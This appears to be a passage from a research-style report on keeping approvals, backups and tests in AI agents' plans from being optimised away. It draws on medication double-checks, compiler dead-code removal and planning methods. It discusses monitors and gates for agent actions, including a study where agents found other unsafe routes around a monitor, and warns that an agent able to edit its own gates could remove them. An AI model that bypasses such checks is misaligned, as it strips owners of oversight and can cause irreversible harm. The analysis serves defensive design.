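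The two reviewers in the example have a correlation of about 0.28. With a correlation of 0.56, they would miss about 6% of errors together, six times as many as if they were independent. Judging answers differs from checking an agent's plan, so the correlation for a given pair of checks could be higher or lower.

It is also unclear whether using a model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in shared errors between leading models from the same company and those from different ones. Their leading models shared few errors with the open-weight ones, but the open-weight ones were wrong far more often. A majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three best models alone. So a second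 check should have different weaknesses from the first and also be good at finding errors.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites studies in which such checks caught up to 95% of errors. Catching 95% would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. The guidance advises that the second person work without knowing the first person's result. Someone who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 units of insulin has already suggested the answer. Even independent checks are less likely to catch errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label, because both people see the same label.

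In practice, the two checks in a double-check are rarely independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 1% of the 3,563 got an independent one. For 92.5%, one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. The researchers found no significant link between these required double-checks and fewer errors.

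When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Those nurses may have been more careful anyway, so the checks themselves may not explain the difference. But the result suggests that requiring a second check is not enough to make it useful. A record of the check is not enough either. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, notes that a documented check may not have been independent.

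Specific instructions can help a second check catch more errors. In a simulation that ISMP cites, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. For B3, the equivalent would be to ask the owner whether each pair has the same date of birth instead of asking for approval of the whole list.

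Repeated checks can also hide a gap. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the chemotherapy dose. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all calculate or confirm it, while nobody verifies that this is the right day and cycle for the treatment. ISMP recommends adding the missing check instead of having another nurse recalculate the body surface area.

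### Is the check worth its cost?

A check that looks for errors is worth keeping if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that there is an error to find, and d, the added detection, is the share of such errors that only this check catches. L is the loss if an error gets through, including the loss to customers, and c is the cost of the check, including delays and false alarms.

Suppose the merge list has a 5% chance of containing a wrong pair, and merging that pair would cost $20,000. The owner and the colleague each miss 10% of errors, and each review costs $80 in working time. These figures are invented for illustration.

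| Check | Added detection | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's review | 90% | $900 | $80 | Yes |
| Colleague's review, if the two are independent | 9% | $90 | $80 | Just about |
| Colleague's review, if 30% of misses have a shared cause | 6.5% | $65 | $80 | No |
| A program that compares dates of birth and catches half of what the owner misses | 5% | $50 | $1 | Yes |

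Assuming independence would make the colleague's review look worthwhile when it isn't. The program catches slightly less but costs almost nothing, so it is the better second check. This conclusion depends on the estimates. If a wrong merge cost more than about $24,600, the colleague's review would be worth $80 even with the shared cause.

By a rough calculation, double-checking medicines can take many hours for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If both figures applied to the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill,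 but probably not for a mild painkiller.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. Its model weighs the time a user spends confirming an agent's work against the time it takes to locate an error noticed late and redo the steps after it. In one example, an agent has five steps, and the early ones are less reliable. After confirming the first step, the user does best to confirm again after the second and the third, then let the last two run without a check between them.

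In a test with 48 people who supervised simulated agents, the model's schedule reduced the time per task by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can always redo a step. For an irreversible deletion, L would have to include much more than the user's time.

The cost rule also doesn't apply to permission. If the company requires the owner's approval before a merge, the agent can't skip B3 just because it calculates that the approval isn't worth $80. Someone with the authority to change the requirement has to decide whether to skip it.

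### Approval fatigue

A good argument for removing approvals is that too many of them make people careless, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to that post, from March, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August. These rates alone don't show that people were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

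The August post also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. An automatic classifier, which reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

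The testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only 6 commands that it let through, so both together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. In the cost rule, that is 0.6 percentage points of added detection for dozens of interruptions.

The testers knew they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through and asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would probably include changes to the customer database.

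Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between the two groups might explain part of the gap.

Research outside Anthropic also suggests this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

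Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure.

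An unnecessary approval therefore takes time and makes people less likely to notice a problem in the next request, which might be B3. This is a good reason to remove approvals for harmless steps, such as reading a file or making a backup. People seem to think harder about some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual actions, although someone may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

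### Remove, replace, combine or keep

| Decision | When it makes sense | Customer-account example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | All five conditions hold and a second look isn't worth its cost | Running the same test again on the same unchanged backup |
| Replace | Another check catches more for the same cost, or nearly as much for far less | Comparing dates of birth automatically instead of asking a colleague |
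| Combine | The checks differ, but one step can properly do the work of both | Sending the owner both lists in one message |
| Keep | A condition fails and nothing else does the job, or someone with authority requires the check | Getting approval of the pairs before B4 |

Replacing a person with software works best when the question is precise. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but suggests that a second nurse may be better for catching mistakes in programming an infusion pump. For coding agents, one replacement is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, but warns that this works only if the sandbox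 is configured correctly. An "always allow" setting also reduces requests, but it approves future commands that nobody has seen.

To combine A3 and B3, the agent can send the owner one message with the deletion list and the merge list, and ask for a separate answer to each. This interrupts the owner once instead of twice, and the owner still sees everything. The agent should base the merge list on the records that will remain after the deletion, so that the owner doesn't approve a pair that will no longer exist. Just before B4, the agent compares the current records with what the owner approved and asks again only about pairs that have changed.

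The company can also combine the backups if it stops all other changes to the database while the agent works. The agent makes one full copy before A4, tests it, and keeps the approved deletion list. If the merge goes wrong, the company restores the copy and deletes the listed accounts again. This gives it the same records that B1 would have saved, so it can drop B1 and B2. If staff and customers can still make changes during the work, it has to keep both steps.

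## Marking a check so that it cannot be merged away

Deciding that B2 and B3 must stay only helps if the planner acts on that decision. Programmers have long had the same problem with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and remove steps that don't affect the result. Compilers are only an analogy for what an agent might do, because they follow fixed rules, unlike language models. But the problems programmers have had with them are publicly documented in detail, including several marking methods that didn't work.

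### The null check in Linux

In July 2009, a security flaw became public in Linux's tun driver, which lets ordinary programs act as network devices. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012) reproduce the faulty code in *Undefined Behavior*. These are the important lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, which holds the address of some data in memory. The first line reads from that address. The other two lines are a check: if the pointer is null, meaning that its address is zero and there is no data, the function stops and returns an error. The programmer had put the check one line too late, and the compiler, GCC, then removed it:

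1. The C language doesn't define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer, so a compiler may assume that this never happens.
2. The first line reads through `tun`, so GCC treats `tun` as not null from then on.
3. The condition `!tun` can then never be true, so the check has no effect.
4. GCC deletes the check.

GCC assumes that reading through a null pointer would already have halted the program, according to its manual, quoted in Red Hat's bug report (2009). This isn't always true in the Linux kernel, because an attacker could arrange for address zero to hold valid data. The read then succeeded and the function carried on. Local users could gain privileges this way, according to MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009).

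Developers had first discussed the bug as a crash, in a thread that Miller (2009) answered on 6 July. Reordering the lines fixes only this function. In *Add -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks to gcc CFLAGS*, Greg KH (2009) circulated a broader fix, a compiler flag that makes GCC keep null checks throughout the kernel even if they look useless. The flag also protects misplaced checks that nobody has found yet.

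Wang and colleagues describe another case in which a compiler removed a fix. A specially prepared disk could make Linux's ext4 file system divide by zero, so a programmer added a check that the divisor wasn't zero. The divisor came from shifting the number 1 to the left by an amount read from the disk. C doesn't define what happens when a shift is too large, so the compiler Clang assumed this never happens and the result is never zero. It therefore deleted the check, which left the code as vulnerable as before.

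### Passwords that stay in memory

A program that handles a password should erase it from memory afterwards, in case a later fault exposes that memory. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, show how compilers remove this safeguard:

1. The program checks the password and then calls `memset` to overwrite it with zeros.
2. It calls `free` to give the memory back, and never reads the zeros.
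3. The zeros therefore have no effect on the program's result. Compiler writers call this a dead store.
4. The compiler deletes the overwriting, and the password stays in memory.

The C standard permits this. In a passage quoted in the Software Engineering Institute's (SEI) coding advice, it lets a compiler skip a computation if nothing uses the value and there are no needed side effects. The standard doesn't count the contents of memory that a program can no longer reach as part of the program's result. Action Elimination likewise removed the backups when A4 and B4 didn't require them.

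Michael Howard, a security specialist, warned about this on a mailing list in November 2002. Tedesco (2002) replied that his version of GCC didn't seem to remove the call, so the safeguard could work with one compiler and disappear with another. Failed erasures were still causing harm more than a decade later. They helped cause a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, that could let a malicious server read users' private keys until it was fixed in January 2016.

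### How programmers mark a step

| Mark | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler flag | Turns off one kind of removal for the whole program | Some removals have no flag, and some programs run slower |
| `volatile` | Tells the compiler to carry out every access to certain data | The standard doesn't guarantee that the usual way of using it for erasure works |
| Separate file | Hides from the compiler that a function only writes zeros | A later optimisation can combine the files and see what the function does |
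| Memory barrier | Tells the compiler that the next instruction may read the memory | Clang could still remove an erasure before one common form of barrier |
| `memset_explicit` | Erases memory, and the standard states that compilers should never remove it | The standard expresses this as an intention |

When Wang and colleagues compiled 12 test programs with three of these flags, two ran slower, one of them by 7.2% with GCC and 9.0% with Clang. The Apache web server's developers left the optimisations on and corrected their code instead.

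A mark that hides a step's purpose stops working once a compiler can infer that purpose. Even Linux's own erasing function, `memzero_explicit`, needed strengthening. Levin (2018) sent a patch for older kernels titled *lib: make memzero_explicit more robust against dead store elimination*. The stronger version specifies to the compiler exactly which memory the next instruction may read.

An explicit mark is more dependable, but C took a long time to get one. *memset_explicit* (Ojeda, 2021) records a C standards committee vote of 14 to 0, with two abstentions, for an erasing function that compilers may not remove. The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, added the function in version 2.43 in January 2026, more than 23 years after Howard's warning. Programmers also disagreed about what the mark required. During work on another C library, Ballman (2024) objected to letting `memset_explicit`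 behave just like `memset` until the standard required otherwise.

### Labels and specific preconditions

The simplest way to mark a check in a plan is to add a label, such as "B3 (protected)". The label works like a comment in source code. In one Linux file that Wang and colleagues examined, a comment says a division is there to "provoke a signal" if a value is zero. Clang removes the division anyway, because compilers ignore comments. Action Elimination would ignore a label too, since it reads only preconditions and effects. A language model may follow the label, especially if it includes the reason for the check, but may also drop it when rewriting the plan. Agent software can pin the label so that summaries keep it, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

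A precondition is stronger because the plan is invalid without it. It has to name the action and the object. If B4 requires only "approved", A3 satisfies it, but if B4 requires "owner approved merging list 7", approval of the deletion list or of list 6 is not enough.

Writing such preconditions takes care. A survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions in ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A company could let a model draft the preconditions, but someone who knows the database should read them before any planner uses them.

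An effect can also cancel a check. A backup test shows that the company can recover the accounts as they were at the time of the backup. If A4 deletes the fact "backup tested" when it deletes the accounts, B4 can no longer rely on that test.

### A third description of the customer accounts

The general requirements in the second description kept the checks for task A but none of those for task B. This version has separate approvals, and any change to the accounts cancels the backup and its test:

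| Step | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1: back up | Nothing | "backup current" | Nothing |
| A2 and B2: test the backup | "backup current" | "backup tested" | Nothing |
| A3: approve the deletion list | Nothing | "deletion approved" | Nothing |
| A4: delete | "backup tested", "deletion approved" | "inactive accounts deleted" | "backup current", "backup tested" |
| B3: approve the merge list | Nothing | "merge approved" | Nothing |
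| B4: merge | "backup tested", "merge approved" | "duplicates merged" | "backup current", "backup tested" |

The goal is the same as before, and again none of these facts holds at the start. Starting from A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4, Action Elimination gives this result:

| Step tried | Later steps that go with it | Are both goals still achieved? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, and then A4, which needs a tested backup | No, the inactive accounts remain |
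| A2 | A4 | No, the inactive accounts remain |
| A3 | A4, which needs its own approval | No, the inactive accounts remain |
| A4 | None | No, the inactive accounts remain |
| B1 | B2, because A4 cancelled the earlier backup, and then B4 | No, the duplicates remain |
| B2 | B4, because A4 cancelled the earlier test | No, the duplicates remain |
| B3 | B4, because A3 covers only the deletion | No, the duplicates remain |
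| B4 | None | No, the duplicates remain |

All eight steps stay. No group of steps can be removed either, so the greedy version also keeps all eight, however long the owner takes to reply.

Both changes are necessary. The method would still remove B1 and B2 if there were separate approvals but no cancelling effects, and it would remove B3 if there were cancelling effects but only one general approval.

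The new description also rules out doing all the checks first. In the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, A4, B4, the deletion (A4) cancels both backup tests, so B4 can't go ahead. The planner has to move B1 and B2 after A4. B3 can stay before A4 if the merge list already accounts for the deletion. Otherwise, A4 should cancel "merge approved" as well.

The planner still assumes that a test succeeds and that nothing outside the plan changes the accounts. If a colleague edits a customer's record after B2, no step in the plan deletes "backup tested". The description must also cover every tool that can change the table, or a planner could drop the checks by switching tools.

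### Protecting the link between a check and its action

Some planners record why each step is in the plan. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* describes a partial plan as actions, the order they must follow, the values of their parameters, and causal links. A causal link records which step supplies a fact that a later step needs. For example, B2 supplies "backup tested" to B4.

The planner protects each link from steps that would break it. Suppose the company adds a third task, C, which imports new customers and so invalidates the backup and its test. If merging the plans puts C between B2 and B4, C would break the link, so the planner has to move C before B1 or after B4. Weld (1994), *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, is the standard introduction to this kind of planning.

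This protects the fact but not necessarily the step that supplies it. Suppose the owner and a colleague both review the merge list. If both reviews add "merge approved", the planner can link B4 to either one and drop the other. To keep both, someone can forbid the planner from changing the links, or use two facts, "owner approved" and "colleague approved". Two facts are usually better because they also work with planners that don't record links, and because a fixed link would stop the company's planner from replacing the colleague with a cheaper program that does the same job.

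### Rules for the whole plan

A rule can also apply to everything that happens during a plan. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) introduced an extension of PDDL for a planning competition. It can require a condition to hold always, at some point, or before another condition does. For the customer accounts, a rule could require "merge approved" to have been true before the duplicates are merged. That rule would still be satisfied if the approval had since expired, so it doesn't replace the cancelling effects.

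PDDL3 has both strict and soft rules, as Gerevini and Long (2006) explain in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. A plan that breaks a soft rule is still valid but, according to Planning.wiki, may receive a penalty. If the penalty is 3 points for breaking the approval rule and 8 for waiting for the owner, the plan with the lowest total skips the approval, so a protected check needs a strict rule.

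A rule about states can require a check only if some fact records that the check was done. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes rules about the actions themselves, such as requiring a truck to be refuelled before it is driven. These rules suit a check that only reads something, without changing any facts. But if a rule requires only that B2 come before B4, B2 can test an old backup and still satisfy it.

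Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had a more direct safety purpose. In their example, someone tells a software agent to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They propose a rule called dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition such as "file f is on tape or still exists". A plan satisfies the rule if, for every file f and every action j:

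if C(f) holds at the start, C(f) still holds after action j

Before the planner adds an action, it works out whether any of the action's effects could break the rule. If one could, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and can go into the plan.
- **Confront:** if the effect happens only under certain circumstances, the planner makes sure that they don't arise.
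- **Evade:** the planner makes another part of the condition true, for example by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse:** the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

For a command that deletes an existing file, the planner has only the last two options, which are to back up the file or leave it alone. This rule can therefore add a backup that was missing from the plan, while a label can only keep one that is already there. If no safe plan exists, the agent must refuse the user's request.

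For task B, the rule could be that every pair of accounts stays separate unless the owner has approved merging them. All the pairs are separate at the start, so B4 would break the rule for any pair without approval. The rule applies to the outcome, so it also covers a different merge tool, as long as someone has described that tool's effects correctly.

The rule's wording still matters, because a file can count as "on tape" when only last week's version was saved, and the rule would then allow the agent to delete this week's. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the complete starting state and that nothing else changes the world. Testing an effect against a rule is quick, but avoiding harm can make the search for a plan much longer, and in some cases the search may never finish.

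They also define a weaker rule, restore(C), for tidying up. C has to hold only at the end, and the user's goal takes priority over the rule. This suits recompressing a file after reading it, but not getting an approval, which is useless after the merge.

### Verification functions

The marks described so far work on predicted effects. A planner can also attach a test to each subtask to find out what actually happened. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriMAP, a system that does this with language models.

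A stronger model divides the task into subtasks and writes verification functions for each one. Some are short programs that test the format or content of the output, and others are written instructions for a model to judge it. A cheaper model carries out each subtask. If its output fails any of the checks, the cheaper model gets the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the output still fails, the stronger model writes a new plan.

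The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two hard benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini doing the subtasks.

| Method | Programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | Mathematics (Olympiads) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without verification | 28.4 | 21.4 |
| Planning with a general verifier | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Planning with verification functions | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 working alone with tools | 36.5 | 40.8 |

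Specific tests helped more than asking a model to judge each result in general, though in mathematics the gain over the stronger model working alone was small. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the specific tests did worse than the general judge on questions that required searching several documents (64.6% against 79.0%). These models are old, but the comparison between general and specific tests may still be useful.

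Xu and colleagues measured correct answers but did not measure whether safety checks survived. An agent in their tasks could retry a wrong answer without doing harm, while the company may not be able to undo a wrong merge. For the customer accounts, the important functions are therefore the ones for B2 and B3, and B4 should start only after both pass. The function for B2 could restore the backup to a separate database and compare the number of accounts. The function for B3 could compare the approved list with the list B4 is about to use.

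In VeriMAP, the planner writes the functions and can write new ones when it replans. A planner that leaves out B3 would also leave out B3's function. The company should therefore write the functions for protected checks itself and add them to every plan that merges accounts.

### A gate with single-use approvals

A gate is the strongest of these marks because it doesn't depend on the plan. Even if the planner has dropped B3, the merge can't happen without a valid approval. For B4, a gate could work as follows:

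1. The agent sends the gate the exact list of pairs to merge.
2. The gate shows this list to the owner and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes.
3. If the owner approves, the gate stores a record with the action, the fingerprint, the owner's name, an expiry time and the status "unused".
4. When the agent calls B4, the gate compares the fingerprints. It also confirms that someone has tested a backup made after the deletion, and that none of the listed accounts has changed since that backup.
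5. If everything matches, the gate merges the accounts and changes the status to "used" in a single database transaction, so that either both happen or neither does.

Limiting the approval to one use matters if, for example, the reply gets lost and the agent calls B4 again, because the gate can return the earlier result instead of repeating the merge. If the merge fails, the transaction leaves the approval unused, so the owner doesn't need to approve the same list again.

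The gate must control every route to the accounts. The agent's own login should let it read them but not change them, because otherwise it could bypass the gate with a direct database command. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of transaction agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, and this one rests on a single study. But it suggests that a gate should report which check is missing, so the agent can do it instead of looking for a way around it.

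### What each mark costs

| Mark | Main cost | Who can remove it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Almost nothing | Anyone who rewrites the plan, including the agent | The planner ignores it |
| Specific precondition | Describing each action and object | Whoever edits the action descriptions | A tool without the precondition does the same thing |
| Cancelling effect | Listing what each action changes, and repeating checks | Whoever edits the action descriptions | Someone outside the plan changes the data |
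| Protected causal link | Less freedom to improve the plan | Whoever controls the planner's settings | The step stays but examines the wrong thing |
| Rule for the whole plan | Slower planning, and sometimes no plan at all | Whoever controls the planner's rules | The rule is soft, or an action's effects are missing |
| Verification function | Extra model calls and retries | The planner, unless someone else supplies the function | The function tests the wrong thing or runs too late |
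| Gate with single-use approvals | Building and maintaining it, and waiting for people | The database administrator | Another route to the data is open, or the owner approves without reading |

The order is approximate, since a well-written precondition is better than a verification function that accepts anything. The right-hand columns also show why one mark is often not enough. For the customer accounts, it makes sense to use both the third description, so that the planner produces a sensible plan, and a gate on A4 and B4, in case it doesn't. Reading a customer's record before sending a newsletter probably needs only a label.

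Whoever is accountable for the harm a mark prevents should decide whether to remove it. For B3, this is the owner of the accounts. If the agent can edit the action descriptions or the gate's settings, it can remove the protection while trying to fix an error.

### Missing marks, too many marks and empty checks

A good mark doesn't help where people forget to use it. Of the eleven security projects that Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues examined, four erased sensitive data with a method that could fail. Another four had an effective method but didn't use it everywhere. In one of these, the backup service Tarsnap, the compiler could remove ten erasures. Only three projects used an effective method consistently.

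One solution is to protect likely safeguards by default. The researchers modified a compiler to keep any overwriting that might be an erasure, even if unmarked, and found almost no loss of speed. A planner could similarly keep every backup, test and approval before an irreversible action unless someone has marked it as removable. It could also list the checks it has removed. Sabin (2009) suggested something like this after the Linux flaw, asking why GCC didn't warn programmers when it found a null check that seemed useless.

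Keeping every check can create unnecessary work. The third description requires B1 and B2 even when the company has stopped all other changes and one full backup would be enough. The company can avoid this by adding a second version of B4 that requires "other changes stopped", "full copy tested" and "deletion list saved" instead of "backup current" and "backup tested". Unnecessary approvals are worse than unnecessary backups because they also add to approval fatigue.

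A check can also stay in the plan and achieve nothing. C's older erasing function, `memset_s`, takes two sizes. If a programmer sets either to zero by mistake, the function runs as required but erases nothing. Similarly, B2 could successfully restore an empty file, or the owner could approve a message whose attachment didn't load. A planner would still record "backup tested" or "merge approved".

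The record of a check should therefore include evidence of what it examined. For B2, this could be the number of accounts restored and a comparison of a few records with the originals. For B3, it could be the list as the owner saw it, with an answer for each pair. Even a check that works may cover too little. Ojeda notes that copies of a password can remain elsewhere, for example in memory that the system has moved to disk. Similarly, a backup of the accounts table won't recover the customers' orders if B4 also changes the orders table.

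## Shortening an agent's workflow automatically

Several recent optimisers apply compiler methods to agents, looking for steps to combine or skip, mainly to save money and time. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) lists 77 papers and other resources on optimising agents' workflows. It treats verification as one kind of step among many, like searching for documents or running code. An optimiser can add a verification step if that improves its results, or remove one if it doesn't.

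The experiments below measured cost, speed and task success. Most did not measure whether checks survived, and none used anything like the customer accounts. The effects on A2, A3, B2 and B3 described here are therefore inferred from each system's published rules and are not reported failures.

### Finding shortcuts in past runs

Agent Workflow Optimization (AWO), a method from Abuzakuk and colleagues, searches traces of earlier runs for sequences of tool calls that agents often repeat. It turns them into meta-tools, so that the model makes one call instead of several. A meta-tool may or may not include a check. The separate tools remain available, so AWO doesn't delete steps as Action Elimination does.

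AWO first combines the traces into a graph. Each node is a state that a run reached, and each edge is a step to the next state, labeled with the number of runs that took it. At first, two runs share a node only if they made the same calls in the same order. An expert on the application then writes rules for which states to treat as the same.

For AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Spotify, the main rule describes a state like this:

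state = (set of reads so far, list of other actions so far)

A run that rereads a record to verify a change ends at the same node as one that doesn't, because a set ignores order and repetition. This rule alone cut a graph of 82 traces from 2,428 nodes to 1,211. Other rules replaced details such as user numbers with a placeholder, ignored the order of actions in unrelated apps, and folded repeated actions into a loop. All the rules together reduced the graph to 249 nodes.

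AWO then looks for meta-tools:

1. List the edges that at least T runs followed, where T is a chosen threshold. If there are none, stop.
2. Start a candidate meta-tool with the most heavily used edge.
3. If more than half of the runs that continue from there take the same next step, add that step. Repeat until no step has a majority.
4. Save the candidate, replace its sequence in the graph with a single step, and go back to the start.

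The majority rule makes sense for saving calls, because a shortcut that most runs can't use isn't worth building. But it also means that the agents' habits get built into the shortcut. Suppose a company has 100 traces of task B, and T is 50. In every trace, the agent lists the duplicate accounts and then backs them up (B1). In 60 it merges them immediately (B4), and in 40 it tests the backup first (B2). The candidate is then "list, back up, merge", without the test. If the agent had tested the backup in 60 traces, the candidate would have included B2, and every later use of the meta-tool would have run the test.

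### Logins, comments and reviews

People still choose which candidates to turn into meta-tools. For AppWorld, Abuzakuk and colleagues built five, each of which fetches the user's stored passwords and logs in to one app. One of the apps is Venmo, a payment app. The agent still needs a separate call to make a payment, so the user can approve the payment before that call. But if the user wants to approve any access to the payment account, that approval has to come before the meta-tool runs or be part of it.

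The other benchmark, VisualWebArena, has a simulated forum, a classified-ads site and a shop. The shop's `leave_review` tool opens the review tab, scrolls down, selects a star rating, types a title and text, and submits the review. Like `post_comment`, it submits without giving the model a chance to look at the page first.

The rules for merging traces had already hidden such pauses by joining everything an agent typed before pressing the button into one action. An agent that typed half a comment, reread it and then finished it would look the same as one that typed it all at once.

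### Fewer calls, with one fall in success

| Benchmark and model | Change in model calls | Task success without meta-tools | Task success with meta-tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5.1 | −5.6% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| VisualWebArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −10.2% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.1 | −11.9% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues inspected the meta-tools by hand and attributed the fall in the last row to randomness. This is plausible, since the difference is only 6 tasks out of 168. But the gain with GPT-5.1 on AppWorld is also 6 tasks, so it could be chance too. The gain of 4.2 percentage points on VisualWebArena is stronger evidence of a real improvement, since it is about 38 tasks out of 910.

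A weaker model, GPT-OSS 120B, completed more tasks with the meta-tools but also made more calls, including 19% more on the forum tasks. It often failed to track what it had already done, so it used a meta-tool again. Repeating a step is usually harmless for a login but might not be for a merge.

The researchers caution that the merging rules must determine which sequences are equivalent and safe to reuse, which requires knowing what each tool does, changes and returns. When they had a language model write the rules, it reduced a graph from 5,432 nodes to 1,163, but they had no good way to judge whether its rules were correct. There could be thousands of rules, and verifying them might be harder than having an expert do the whole analysis. They warn that a few bad rules could spoil the result, making the search for meta-tools "a gamble".

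In that experiment, the model also labelled each operation as an internal note, a read or a change. Notes didn't count towards the state, and reads counted only the first time. If a model labelled a request for approval as a note, the approval would disappear from the graph before the search for shortcuts began.

### Removing repeated work during a run

AWO prepares its shortcuts in advance, while an optimiser that works during a run can use the current data. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) describes a system for agents that write a plan divided into stages and then write code for each stage. The system looks for savings in the plan before the run, in the code and results during the run, and in the traces of earlier runs.

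One example is a request for a user's four most-played R&B songs. The plan has separate stages for collecting the user's songs, albums and playlists. AgentPRO has the model write the code for all three stages at once, which takes one model call instead of three and about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The combined code still collects everything the separate stages did.

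In a later stage, the model's code sometimes fetched four playlists again just to get the song numbers. AgentPRO replaced these reads with data from the earlier stage, but only after confirming that the code used nothing else from the playlists. If the code had also used the order of the songs, AgentPRO would have kept the original reads.

To reuse the result of an earlier read, AgentPRO requires five things to match:

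- **Identity:** it is the same operation in the same app.
- **Arguments:** the inputs are the same.
- **Authorization:** the agent has the same access rights.
- **State:** the data behind the result hasn't changed.
- **Freshness:** the earlier result is still valid.

If AgentPRO can't establish a condition, it keeps the original step. These conditions resemble the duplicate test but leave out the read's purpose. Omitting it is reasonable for reads, since the same data can serve two purposes, but would be wrong for approvals.

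Ren and Wang have built only part of the design:

| Kind of change | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generation fusion | Has the model write the code for several stages at once | Implemented |
| Context projection | Leaves irrelevant examples out of the prompt | Implemented |
| Observation binding | Uses a fact already established in this run instead of requesting it again | Implemented |
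| Equivalent-read elimination | Reuses the result of a matching read | Implemented |
| Verified boundary elimination | Skips an acknowledgement after confirming that a stage has met its goal | Implemented |
| Dead-operation elimination | Deletes steps that change nothing and whose results nobody uses | General version only proposed |
| Parallel scheduling | Runs independent steps at the same time | General version only proposed |

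A general record of what each action has changed is also only a proposal. Dead-operation elimination would need this information, because a step can be removed safely only if all its effects and every use of its result are known. Without it, the technique could delete a safeguard, just as compilers have removed code that erased passwords from memory.

### Where AgentPRO's savings came from

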